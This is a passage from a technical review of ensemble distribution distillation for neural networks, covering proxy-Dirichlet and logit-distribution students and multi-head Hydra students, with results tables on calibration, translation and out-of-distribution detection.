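$$\rho = \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_1}\right| \Big/ \sum_{k=2}^{K}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\right|$$

For mean distillation, ρ stays near 1 for any number of classes. For the Dirichlet likelihood, the formulas give a ρ of 0.033 with ten classes, 0.0009 with 1,000 and 0.00003 with 40,000. Further training doesn't remove the imbalance. With 1,000 classes, ρ is still only about 0.04 for a student close to the target, and about one in a million for a student that assigns high probability to a wrong class. Training therefore mostly fits how the members' probabilities vary for classes that all of them rate as unlikely.

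### A proxy Dirichlet and a reversed divergence

The repair starts by replacing the members' separate predictions with one Dirichlet, the proxy, which a formula gives directly. Its average is the ensemble's average prediction. Its total concentration β₀ comes from an approximation due to Thomas Minka:

$$\beta_k=\bar p_k\,\beta_0,\qquad \beta_0 = \frac{K-1}{2\sum_{k}\bar p_k\big(\ln \bar p_k-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_m(k|x)\big)}$$

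The sum in the denominator is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's average to its members. It is called the reverse mutual information because ordinary mutual information is the same average with the two arguments swapped. More disagreement among the members makes β₀ smaller and the proxy more spread out. By design, the proxy does not capture finer structure, such as whether the members form two groups.

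The student then has to match the proxy, and here the order of the KL divergence matters. Both orders have the same minimum if the student can match the proxy exactly, but they lead to very different gradients along the way. The forward order, from proxy to student, makes the imbalance worse. In the example with 1,000 classes and β₀ = 100,000, each improbable class has a proxy concentration of 0.01, where the digamma function is about −100, and its gradient is about 104 against 7.5 for the likely class. In the reverse order, from student to proxy, the gradient is

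$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=\alpha_k\big[(\alpha_k-\beta_k)\,\psi'(\alpha_k)-(\alpha_0-\beta_0)\,\psi'(\alpha_0)\big]$$

where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. This depends on differences between the concentrations themselves, so the likely class, with by far the largest concentration in the proxy, has by far the largest gradient. In the same example ρ stays between about 1.3 and 1.7 from ten classes to 40,000.

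Finally, Ryabinin and colleagues added 1 to every concentration of both the proxy and the student, because ψ and ψ′ change very steeply below 1. After division by β₀, the loss for one input is, up to a constant,

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha+1)}\Big[-\sum_{k}\bar p_k\ln\pi_k\Big]+\frac{1}{\beta_0}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha+1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The first term is an upper bound on the cross-entropy between the ensemble's average prediction and the student's, which helps explain why training behaves so much like mean distillation. The second term pulls the student towards a flat Dirichlet, more strongly on inputs where the members disagree and β₀ is therefore small. The division also puts the loss on the same scale as the mean-distillation loss, so the usual training settings still work.

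### Results on ImageNet

Ryabinin and colleagues distilled ten networks with a standard image architecture, ResNet-50, into one. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, both in percent. It covers the ordinary test images and three other sets with the same classes but different kinds of pictures: corrupted images, artistic renditions, and natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

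| Test images | Single network | Mean-distilled | Proxy-trained Dirichlet | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 / 4.8 | 77.0 / 1.6 | 77.1 / 1.6 | 79.0 / 2.3 |
| Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | 39.1 / 11.3 | 40.6 / 5.8 | 40.6 / 4.7 | 43.5 / 4.5 |
| Artistic (ImageNet-R) | 35.0 / 21.3 | 37.0 / 15.8 | 36.9 / 12.1 | 38.8 / 9.8 |
| Hard natural (ImageNet-A) | 4.4 / 51.1 | 3.7 / 46.8 | 3.7 / 42.9 | 3.9 / 42.0 |

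The Dirichlet student matched the mean-distilled one in accuracy and was better calibrated on all three shifted sets. Both students kept well under half of the ensemble's accuracy gain on ordinary images. The original Dirichlet loss has no figure because it never produced a usable model.

The next table gives AUROC for out-of-distribution detection, first using the entropy of the average prediction and then using mutual information. The proxy column gives results for the proxy computed from the ensemble at test time, which separates what is lost by summarising the members as a Dirichlet from what is lost in training. ImageNet-O contains objects from classes absent from ImageNet.

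| Out-of-distribution images | Single network | Mean-distilled | Proxy-trained Dirichlet | Proxy | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes (ImageNet-O) | 0.507 | 0.488 | 0.521 / 0.532 | 0.546 / 0.562 | 0.546 / 0.612 |
| Corrupted | 0.799 | 0.808 | 0.802 / 0.774 | 0.820 / 0.811 | 0.820 / 0.781 |
| Artistic | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.837 / 0.819 | 0.861 / 0.863 | 0.861 / 0.844 |
| Hard natural | 0.858 | 0.872 | 0.868 / 0.847 | 0.890 / 0.865 | 0.888 / 0.872 |

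On the last three sets, entropy was a better score than mutual information for both the ensemble and the student. The mean-distilled student's entropy narrowly beat both of the Dirichlet student's scores, so distribution distillation gained nothing there. Mutual information was clearly the ensemble's better score only on the new classes (0.612 against 0.546), where the student did worst, at 0.532, barely above chance. About 0.05 of the student's 0.08 drop from the ensemble was already lost in the proxy. Ryabinin and colleagues consider ImageNet-O particularly difficult and say that the student comes close to the ensemble on the other sets.

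### What adding 1 does to the mutual information

Adding 1 stabilises training, but it also limits how much disagreement a Dirichlet can express. Take a uniform average over K classes, with the same concentration a for each. The formulas for a Dirichlet's entropy give

$$\mathrm{MI}(a)=\ln K-\big[\psi(Ka+1)-\psi(a+1)\big]$$

This falls as a rises, so if a must be at least 1, the maximum is at a = 1. For whole numbers, ψ(n+1) equals H_n − γ, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the n-th harmonic number and γ is about 0.577. The maximum is therefore

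$$\mathrm{MI}_{\max}=\ln K-(H_K-1)$$

That is 0.19 nats for two classes and 0.37 for ten, and it approaches 1 − γ, about 0.42, as K grows. An ensemble of ten networks can reach ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

The limit of 0.42 isn't peculiar to uniform averages. For any Dirichlet, the mutual information equals

$$\mathrm{MI}=\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}f(\alpha_k)-f(\alpha_0),\qquad f(x)=\psi(x+1)-\ln x$$

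and f is positive and decreasing. If every concentration is at least 1, the mutual information must be below f(1), which is again 1 − γ.

This limit applied to the published results if Ryabinin and colleagues kept the added 1 when they computed the uncertainty, but their main text is unclear on this. They write that they added 1 to the student's concentrations in all experiments, which suggests that they kept it. But their formulas for the uncertainty measures use α = exp(z), without the 1. The results in the table above hint that they followed the formulas. Keeping the 1 mixes the average prediction with a uniform distribution. With many classes, the uniform distribution's share is about 2r/(1+2r), where r is the reverse mutual information. At r = 0.5, half of the probability would be spread evenly over all 1,000 classes. That should change how entropy ranks the images, yet the proxy's entropy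 had nearly the same AUROC as the ensemble's on all four sets.

Keeping or subtracting the 1 makes a large difference to the mutual information. In the example of two members that were nearly certain of opposite classes, the ensemble's mutual information is 0.637 nats and the proxy's concentrations are 0.155 each. The proxy gives 0.50 nats without the 1 and 0.17 with it. Anyone who wants values comparable to the ensemble's should subtract the 1 first, since a perfectly trained student then has exactly the proxy's concentrations. Keeping the 1 holds every strongly disputed input below 0.42 nats, so an alarm threshold of 0.5 nats, for example, would never be reached. This would not show up in AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

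### Translation, speech and dialogue

A translation model generates a sentence one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each step is a classification over the whole vocabulary. A Dirichlet student outputs a new set of concentrations at every step. There are too many possible sentences to sum over, so sentence-level uncertainties are approximated from the steps of generated translations.

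Ryabinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten large English–German translation networks, which had a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens and were trained on the WMT17 dataset. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better), the ensemble scored 30.1, the Dirichlet student 29.5, the mean-distilled student 29.4 and a single network 28.8. The table gives AUROC for detecting unsuitable inputs, first using entropy and then using reverse mutual information.

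| Input in place of English news | Single network | Mean-distilled | Proxy-trained Dirichlet | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tokens | 0.807 | 0.795 | 0.783 / 0.971 | 0.837 / 0.974 |
| Transcribed speech | 0.737 | 0.759 | 0.770 / 0.785 | 0.678 / 0.737 |
| German | 0.328 | 0.354 | 0.383 / 0.709 | 0.395 / 0.824 |
| French | 0.271 | 0.156 | 0.159 / 0.601 | 0.250 / 0.736 |

These results for distribution distillation are much stronger than those on ImageNet. Judged by entropy, every model was more confident on German and French sentences than on the English ones it had learned to translate, so entropy did worse than chance at telling them apart. The ensemble's members still disagreed about the German and French sentences, and the student's measure of that disagreement kept about two thirds of the ensemble's margin over chance for German and two fifths for French.

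Distillation worked poorly for speech recognition. Ryabinin and colleagues distilled six networks with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and the student got 7.1% of words wrong, compared with 6.1% for a single network and 4.2% for the ensemble. The student's reverse mutual information detected recordings of meetings with an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.948 for the ensemble. Its ordinary mutual information scored exactly 0.500 on all three out-of-distribution sets, which suggests that the value hardly varied between recordings. Speech models make extremely confident predictions, which makes the method harder to apply, but Ryabinin and colleagues think the student mainly needed longer training and less regularisation.

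*Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy Performance* (van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues, 2021) uses the proxy loss to distill ten trackers into one for a booking assistant. The tracker is a network that follows what the user wants, and a second network decides what to say next. The distilled tracker's calibration error was 7.1%, close to the ensemble's 6.8% and far below a single tracker's 15.1%, and it took 78 milliseconds per turn instead of the ensemble's 768. In a trial with paid volunteers, 71.6% of dialogues succeeded when the deciding network received the distilled tracker's confidence and mutual information, and 66.3% when it received neither. This gain may come from the confidence rather than the mutual information, because the trial tested confidence alone only with an undistilled tracker, where it raised success from 49.0% to 67.1%.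 In simulated dialogues with the distilled tracker, adding mutual information to confidence raised success from 84.1% to 85.2%.

### Distributions over logits

Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, start from a more general view. Each ensemble member turns the input into a vector of parameters, z_m(x). The student outputs a distribution v over such vectors, and training maximises the likelihood of the members' vectors under it:

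$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln v\big(z_m(x_i);\,g(x_i)\big)$$

where g(x) is the student's output. If the vectors are class probabilities and v is a Dirichlet, this is the original Dirichlet loss. Lindqvist and colleagues instead used logits and a Gaussian, with a separate mean and variance for each logit. To get the uncertainties, one draws logit vectors from the Gaussian, applies the softmax to each and treats the results like the predictions of ensemble members.

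Adding a constant to all of a member's logits leaves its prediction unchanged but would count as disagreement under this loss. To prevent this, Lindqvist and colleagues used one class as a reference and modelled only the other K − 1 logits.

A separate variance for each logit is more flexible than a Dirichlet's single α₀, but it doesn't help when the members are split between two opposing predictions. In the same two-member example, the members' logit differences are 4.6 and −4.6, and the best-fitting Gaussian is centred on zero, far from both. Its mutual information is about 0.43 nats, the same as the best-fitting Dirichlet's, while the ensemble's is 0.637. Separate variances also treat the logits as independent, so the student can't represent an ensemble whose members give "fox" a low logit when they give "dog" a high one, and vice versa.

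Lindqvist and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of ten networks. They corrupted the test images in 16 ways, including blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. The Gaussian student's calibration error was comparable to the ensemble's and among the lowest of all the methods on corrupted images. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the ensemble's and a mean-distilled student's, at least on clean images. A Dirichlet student, trained with annealing, showed the same trade-off. Accuracy and calibration error were both computed from the average prediction alone, so they don't measure how much of the ensemble's disagreement the student kept.

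In *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023), Fathullah, Xia and Gales applied logit students to translation. They tried both a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution. The Laplace has a sharper peak and longer tails, so outlying members affect the fit less. The loss combined mean distillation with a likelihood term for the members' logits, weighted by 0.1. The student needed a second set of outputs, which raised its size from 61 to 78 million parameters.

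The teacher consisted of five snapshots from one training run, taken while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) repeatedly rose and fell. It needed 1.5 times as much training as one network, while five separately trained networks need five times as much. The snapshots detected unfamiliar text about as well as the separately trained networks.

The table gives AUROC with entropy and then mutual information for English–German models. The familiar input was news.

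| Model | Medical text | Reddit comments | Specialised Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.480 / 0.619 | 0.645 / 0.637 | 0.301 / 0.440 |
| Five snapshots (teacher) | 0.490 / 0.626 | 0.638 / 0.631 | 0.317 / 0.474 |
| Proxy-trained Dirichlet | 0.496 / 0.571 | 0.651 / 0.656 | 0.310 / 0.362 |
| Gaussian over logits | 0.595 / 0.717 | 0.663 / 0.640 | 0.358 / 0.440 |
| Laplace over logits | 0.651 / 0.731 | 0.651 / 0.668 | 0.378 / 0.488 |

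With mutual information, the Laplace student beat the separately trained ensemble by 0.11 on medical text. In a second experiment, with larger English–Russian models, it led by about 0.10 on both medical text and Wikipedia articles. Its translation quality was about the same as the ensemble's in both experiments. The Dirichlet student did worse than its teacher on both kinds of text in the first experiment, but roughly matched it in the second.

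### How a student can detect better than its teacher

A student that learns about disagreement only from its teacher shouldn't detect unfamiliar inputs better than the teacher does. To find the source of the student's advantage, Fathullah, Xia and Gales tested the five separately trained networks without the student. They fitted a Laplace distribution to the networks' logits at test time and computed the uncertainties from samples of that distribution instead of from the five predictions. On medical text, this raised the AUROC for mutual information from 0.619 to 0.721, close to the student's 0.731. On Wikipedia articles, the AUROC rose from 0.440 to 0.554, above the student's. On Reddit comments, it fell from 0.637 to 0.561. Much of the advantage therefore comes from summarising the members with a smooth, long-tailed distribution, but the effect depends on the data.

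Part of the explanation is that the ensemble became more confident as its translations grew longer. The medical and Wikipedia sentences average 31 and 35 tokens, against 28 for the news, so the ensemble's total uncertainty was low on them for a reason unrelated to their content. This is why several scores in the table are below 0.5. The Laplace student's total uncertainty hardly varied with length. Reddit comments are shorter, averaging 21 tokens, so the bias helps the ensemble there, which fits the student's smaller lead.

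The long tails also make the student overestimate the range of the members' logits, and its uncertainties were consistently higher than the ensemble's. A student that ranks inputs better than its teacher must also rank them differently. This helps someone who only wants a good detector, but it is a problem for someone who has tested the ensemble and wants the results to carry over to the student, because a high AUROC is not evidence that the student behaves like the ensemble they tested.

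### Continuous outputs

In regression, a network predicts a number, such as a distance or a temperature. Each ensemble member usually outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², which describe a Gaussian over the possible answers. The variance of the combined prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y|x)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

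where μ̄ is the average of the means. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the total is 1 + 4 = 5. If both predict 12 with a variance of 5, the total is also 5, but all of it is aleatoric. The regression version of mean distillation fits one Gaussian to the members' combined prediction. In both cases the best fit has mean 12 and variance 5, so the student can't tell them apart.

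To keep epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separate, Lindqvist and colleagues applied their framework to the two numbers that each member outputs, a mean and a number that a fixed function turns into a positive variance. The student outputs a Gaussian over each of these, so it outputs four numbers. The variance of the Gaussian over the mean is the epistemic uncertainty, and the expected value of the members' variance is the aleatoric uncertainty.

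A Normal-Wishart distribution is the main alternative, and *Regression Prior Networks* uses it. It is a distribution over the mean and the inverse variance of a Gaussian together, and it plays the role that the Dirichlet plays in classification. For a single output it has four parameters: m, κ, a and b. The inverse variance follows a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, and, given a member variance σ², the mean follows a Gaussian centred on m with variance σ²/κ. For a above 1, the two parts are

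$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{b}{a-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{b}{\kappa\,(a-1)}$$

No sampling is needed, and κ alone sets the ratio between the two parts.

Lindqvist and colleagues first tested their student on a noisy sine curve. They trained ten small networks on 1,000 points between −3 and 3, then trained the student on those networks' predictions for unlabeled inputs between −5 and 5. The student reproduced both the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the ensemble's variance, including the growth of the epistemic part outside the original range. The transfer set covered that outer region, which is easy to arrange with a single input variable.

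They also used five standard datasets of real measurements, again with ten networks and one student. The table gives the ensemble's score and then the student's, and lower is better for every score. The sparsification score measures how well uncertainty predicts error. To compute it, one removes test points in order of predicted uncertainty and compares the remaining error with the error left when the points with the largest errors are removed first.

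| Dataset | Root-mean-square error | Negative log-likelihood | Sparsification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 8.08 / 8.64 | 3.47 / 3.80 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
| Wine | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 1.05 | 0.50 / 0.58 |
| Yacht | 2.86 / 3.42 | 3.41 / 4.30 | 0.28 / 0.34 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.11 / 0.12 | −0.72 / −0.27 | 0.30 / 0.37 |
| Power plant | 4.31 / 4.33 | 3.10 / 3.67 | 0.57 / 0.64 |

The student's errors were close to the ensemble's, but its negative log-likelihood was worse on every dataset. Lindqvist and colleagues describe the confidence intervals as largely overlapping, but those for negative log-likelihood on the wine and yacht data do not overlap. Training was sensitive to the random start and occasionally diverged. All three scores use only the total uncertainty, so for real data they do not show whether the student preserved the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

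*Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied a parametric student to a larger problem, estimating depth at every pixel of a photograph. The main teacher was one network run 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. On indoor scenes, the student was as accurate as this teacher and took 0.016 seconds per image instead of 0.74. Its calibration error, which for regression compares predicted ranges with observed frequencies, was 0.051, against the teacher's 0.058. The student outputs one Laplace distribution per pixel, fitted to samples that already include the aleatoric noise, so it gives the total uncertainty but does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

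Shen and colleagues also randomly changed the colours of the student's training images to counter the teacher's unusually low uncertainty on images it had trained on. Without this step, the student's calibration error was 0.054. The error was 0.056 when the teacher was five separately trained networks, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning a distribution from only five predictions.

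## One shared body with a head for each ensemble member

A Dirichlet or Gaussian student summarises the members' predictions as a smooth distribution, which can put much of its probability where no member's prediction lies. A multi-head student avoids this by making one prediction for each member. Tran and colleagues' version, Hydra, passes the input once through a shared body that makes up most of the network, then passes the resulting features through M smaller heads. The average prediction, the entropies and the mutual information are calculated from the heads' outputs exactly as they are for an ensemble.

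### Training each head on its own member

Mean distillation averages the members' predictions and then computes one divergence. Hydra computes a divergence for each member and then averages:

$$L=\frac{T^2}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(\cdot|x_i)\,\|\,q_m(\cdot|x_i)\big)$$

Here q_m is the output of head m, and a temperature T softens both predictions during training. At T = 1, a student with a single output can't bring this loss below the ensemble's mutual information. With separate heads, the loss can reach zero, but only if every head matches its member. For the two members that were nearly certain of opposite classes, a perfectly trained student would reproduce the ensemble's 0.637 nats of mutual information, while the best-fitting Dirichlet gives 0.433.

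In regression, each head outputs a mean and a variance, and the divergence is between two Gaussians:

$$\mathrm{KL}_m=\ln\frac{\hat\sigma_m}{\sigma_m}+\frac{\sigma_m^2+(\mu_m-\hat\mu_m)^2}{2\hat\sigma_m^2}-\frac{1}{2}$$

where the hats mark the head's values. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, two well-trained heads reproduce both the aleatoric variance of 1 and the epistemic variance of 4. The loss divides an error in the mean by the variance, though. If both heads predicted 12 with the right variance, each would have a loss of 2 nats at a variance of 1 but only 0.08 at a variance of 25. So the heads have little reason to learn disagreements that are small compared with the noise.

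Training has two phases. In the first, the student has one head and learns the ensemble's average prediction, as in mean distillation. Once this converges, the head is copied to make M heads, one for each ensemble member, and training continues with each head learning to match its own member. Tran and colleagues sometimes had difficulty getting the network to converge without this scheme. When other ways of initializing the heads did work, two-phase training was usually faster.

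All the heads are identical when the second phase starts. If they output the ensemble's exact average, the remaining loss is the average mutual information on the transfer set (computed from the softened predictions if T is above 1), and the second phase can reduce the loss by at most this amount. Hydra's transfer set appears to be the ensemble's own training data, where the members nearly agree, so the possible reduction is small.

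### Where the network branches

The branching point can be anywhere between two extremes. If the network branches at the input, the student is a full ensemble again. If it never branches, it is an ordinary mean-distilled student. Suppose that a head has a share h of the cost of one ensemble member, and that the body and one head together cost as much as one member. The student's cost, as a share of the ensemble's, is then

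$$\frac{(1-h)+Mh}{M}=h+\frac{1-h}{M}$$

However many members there are, this share can't fall below h.

For CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues distilled an ensemble of 50 ResNet-20s, which are small image networks. Each of the student's heads was a copy of the last residual block (two convolutional layers with a shortcut around them) and the output layer. The published totals imply that a head had about 27% of one network's parameters and needed about 12% of its operations. The whole student had 28.7% of the ensemble's parameters and needed 13.3% of its operations. For MNIST (handwritten digits), they used a different architecture, and the student had 17.6% of the ensemble's parameters and needed 27.7% of its operations.

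These savings depend on the size of the teacher. A mean-distilled or Dirichlet student uses as many parameters and operations as one network, or 2% of the ensemble's total. The CIFAR-10 Hydra uses as many parameters as 14 networks and nearly as many operations as seven. An ordinary ensemble of five networks would use fewer of both, and five networks usually give most of an ensemble's benefit. Tran and colleagues did not include a five-network ensemble in their comparison.

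A larger head of three residual blocks seemed to match the ensemble's mutual information better on shifted images. If those blocks are the last three of ResNet-20, they hold about three quarters of its parameters, so the student would need roughly three quarters as much storage as the ensemble.

### How much disagreement the heads kept

The next table gives results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with student figures averaged over three runs.

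| | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.923 | 0.239 | 0.1055 |
| Hydra | 0.899 | 0.318 | 0.0074 |
| Mean-distilled | 0.893 | 0.360 | – |
| Dirichlet | 0.873 | 0.439 | 0.0280 |

Hydra made the best average predictions of the three students but kept only about 7% of the ensemble's mutual information. The Dirichlet student kept about 27%, even though its output can represent far fewer patterns of disagreement. Because Hydra's heads hardly disagreed, its advantage over mean distillation may come from its extra parameters or longer training. Tran and colleagues describe these two students' mutual information as comparable and acknowledge that both values are well below the ensemble's.

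Tran and colleagues also measured the average absolute difference between each student's mutual information and the ensemble's. Lower is better, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Test images | Dirichlet | Hydra |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.000026 ± 0.000033 | 0.000031 ± 0.000005 |
| MNIST, shifted | 0.194 ± 0.008 | 0.155 ± 0.028 |
| MNIST, rotated | 0.294 ± 0.011 | 0.053 ± 0.012 |
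| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), MNIST models | 0.164 ± 0.167 | 0.272 ± 0.086 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.088 ± 0.137 | 0.098 ± 0.074 |
| CIFAR-10, translated | 0.133 ± 0.032 | 0.165 ± 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 0.088 ± 0.153 | 0.094 ± 0.137 |
| House numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 models | 0.392 ± 0.121 | 0.361 ± 0.119 |

Hydra has a clear advantage only on rotated digits. In the four rows for CIFAR-10 models, the gaps between the students are no larger than the variation between runs. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Hydra scores 0.098, barely better than the 0.1055 a student would score by always predicting zero mutual information, meaning no disagreement between ensemble members.

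On the translated images, the Dirichlet student's total and aleatoric uncertainties were both larger than the ensemble's, while Hydra's followed the ensemble's more closely. The Dirichlet student's two errors may have partly cancelled, which would explain some of its better mutual information on these images. Tran and colleagues report no AUROC for out-of-distribution detection, so it is unclear how well Hydra ranks inputs. If its mutual information were exactly 7% of the ensemble's on every image, it would rank the images the same way the ensemble does.

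The MNIST figures for the Dirichlet student appear to conflict. In the table above, the average absolute difference between its mutual information and the ensemble's is 0.000026 nats. In a separate MNIST table, the student's mutual information averages 0.1158 nats and the ensemble's averages 0.00001. An average absolute difference can't be smaller than the difference between the averages, so at least one of these figures is wrong or measures something else. The Dirichlet results on digits are therefore weak evidence for either student.

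Tran and colleagues tested regression on nine standard datasets. Hydra had a lower negative log-likelihood than mean distillation on eight of them and matched it on the ninth. On the energy-efficiency data, it reached 1.44, against 1.52 for mean distillation and 1.28 for the ensemble. Across the eight datasets, it closed between 6% and 78% of the gap between mean distillation and the ensemble. Tran and colleagues credit Hydra's more flexible output, which is a mixture of several Gaussians where mean distillation has one. They did not report epistemic and aleatoric variance separately, so these scores don't show whether the heads disagreed on the same inputs as the ensemble members.

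### Why heads on shared features agree

Heads on a shared body have the same weakness as the noisy predictions in self-distribution distillation. If the body gives an unfamiliar image the features of a familiar one, every head treats it as familiar.

Training also makes the heads more alike. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, studied this without distillation. They used a last-layer ensemble, which has several linear heads on one frozen body, and trained every head on the true labels. They scored the difference between the heads' weights from 0 (parallel) to 1 (at right angles). On a small image network, 32 heads that started from different random values scored 0.037 after training.

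When the body is frozen, as in Gillis and Spadon's experiment, a simple explanation for such collapse is that the cross-entropy loss of a linear head on fixed features is convex. Unlike a whole network's loss, it has no separate local minima for heads with different random starts to reach. Gillis and Spadon instead attribute such collapse to the gradients that the heads share through the body, but this can't explain their result because heads share no gradients through a frozen body.

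Hydra's heads have an advantage here because each has its own target, but this helps only on inputs where the targets differ. On training images, the targets are mostly the same.

### Hydra+ and the weights of the heads

Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022), in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, a short work-in-progress paper, tried to replace Hydra's two phases with a single training run. They found that Hydra's loss alone could not make the heads diverse in one run, so their method, Hydra+, combines four losses:

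$$L=(1-\alpha)L_1+\alpha\big[(1-\beta)L_2+\beta L_3\big]+\lambda L_4$$

- L₁ is the cross-entropy between each head's prediction and the true label.
- L₂ compares the student's average prediction with the ensemble's.
- L₃ is Hydra's loss, which compares each head with its own member.
- L₄ is a diversity term. For each layer of each head, it measures the cosine similarity between that head's weights and the average weights of all the heads, so lowering it turns the heads' weights in different directions.

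Hydra+ can also have fewer heads than the ensemble has members. With 20 members and five heads, each head learns from four members and minimizes L₃ by outputting their average, so disagreement within each group is lost. If the members' predictions vary independently in a regression task, the variance between the five averages is only about a fifth of the variance between the 20 members. Ferianc and Rodrigues found it useful to increase λ as the number of heads fell, so more of the student's spread then comes from the diversity term.

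They tested Hydra+ with ensembles of 20 networks. They also trained the Hydra baseline in a single run, without the two-phase scheme that Tran and colleagues recommended. The table gives classification error and expected calibration error in percent.

| | House numbers, error | House numbers, calibration error | CIFAR-10, error | CIFAR-10, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 20 | 7.20 | 3.81 | 10.92 | 4.62 |
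| Dirichlet | 8.91 | 6.45 | 11.80 | 9.70 |
| Hydra, 20 heads | 7.49 | 3.10 | 11.44 | 4.83 |
| Hydra+, 20 heads | 7.56 | 3.08 | 11.54 | 3.74 |
| Hydra+, 5 heads | 7.67 | 3.69 | 11.29 | 6.47 |

Hydra+ had about the same error as Hydra, and its only clear gain was in calibration on CIFAR-10. With 20 heads, it needed 37% of the ensemble's operations and 34% of its parameters on CIFAR-10, and 13% of the operations and 56% of the parameters on house numbers. The diversity term lengthened training by about 6% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on house numbers.

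Ferianc and Rodrigues brightened, rotated or shifted the test images and compared histograms of the student's and the ensemble's uncertainties. Hydra+ matched the ensemble more closely than Hydra did for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the published comparison covers only one training run. A student could also match the ensemble's histogram while having high uncertainty for different images.

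In their toy problems, most of the student's epistemic uncertainty came from the diversity term, which makes the heads' weights differ. This term does not use the ensemble's predictions, so nothing in it makes the heads disagree on the same inputs as the ensemble members. The ensemble still mattered. Randomly reassigning members to heads during training removed the heads' individuality. Students of small ensembles, such as those with five networks, captured barely any uncertainty whatever the settings.

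### Making the outputs differ

Heads with different weights can still make similar predictions. Gillis and Spadon added a penalty that pushed the heads' weight vectors towards right angles to each other. This raised the weight-difference score from 0.037 to 0.981, but the predictions still hardly differed. The problem is worse when the penalty acts on an intermediate layer, because the layer above can undo its effect.

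They then penalised the heads' activations directly. Each of the K heads first computes a small vector of D numbers from the shared features and then classifies from that vector. Z is a matrix with one row for each of the N training inputs, holding the vectors of all the heads side by side, with each column centred on zero. The penalty is

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{KD}\left\|\frac{1}{N}Z^{\top}Z-I\right\|_F^2$$

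where the double bars and the F mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The matrix ZᵀZ/N holds the covariances between activations, so the penalty falls as different heads' activations become uncorrelated across inputs.

One experiment compared ten heads with ten separate networks. The models were trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then tested on detecting images from the other five classes and photographs of house numbers. Prediction variance measures how much the members' probabilities differ on familiar images. The AUROC figures are based on mutual information, except those for the single network, which are based on the probability of the top class.

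| | Prediction variance (×10⁻³) | Calibration error (%) | AUROC, held-out classes | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 11.9 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads with weight penalty | 0.05 | 13.5 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads with activation penalty | 9.3 | 9.0 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Ten separate networks | 22.1 | 3.5 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The activation penalty recovered about 40% of the separate networks' variance and part of their advantage in calibration, but detection of unfamiliar images got worse. Gillis and Spadon attribute this to the small network's poor features. With a stronger body (a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes) and 32 heads, the penalty raised the AUROC of the heads' disagreement from 0.843 to 0.858 on similar images and from 0.892 to 0.912 on very different ones. But the original classifier's top-class probability, with no extra heads, did about as well,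 at 0.859 and 0.909.

Too strong a penalty worsens both detection and calibration. On the same ResNet-18, increasing it eightfold lowered the AUROC figures to 0.765 and 0.833 and raised calibration error from 0.8% to as much as 20.6%. On handwritten digits, the penalised heads' predictions had about twice the variance of the separate networks', but detection was no better. As with Hydra+, the penalty doesn't use an ensemble's predictions, so the heads can disagree as much as an ensemble's members would, but on different inputs.

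Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, instead chose inputs on which the heads should disagree. They worked with satellite images and spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses over time, and attached five small heads to each frozen body. They first looked at what makes separately trained networks disagree. Blurring the images raised the mutual information of a five-network ensemble from 0.023 on clean images to between 0.263 and 0.288. They then blurred about 30% of the training images and trained the heads with

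$$L=L_{\text{CE}}-0.3\,D_{\text{JS}}$$

where the first term is the cross-entropy on clean images and the second is the heads' Jensen–Shannon divergence on blurred ones, which is another name for their mutual information. The heads thus learn to classify clean images correctly while disagreeing as much as possible about blurred ones.

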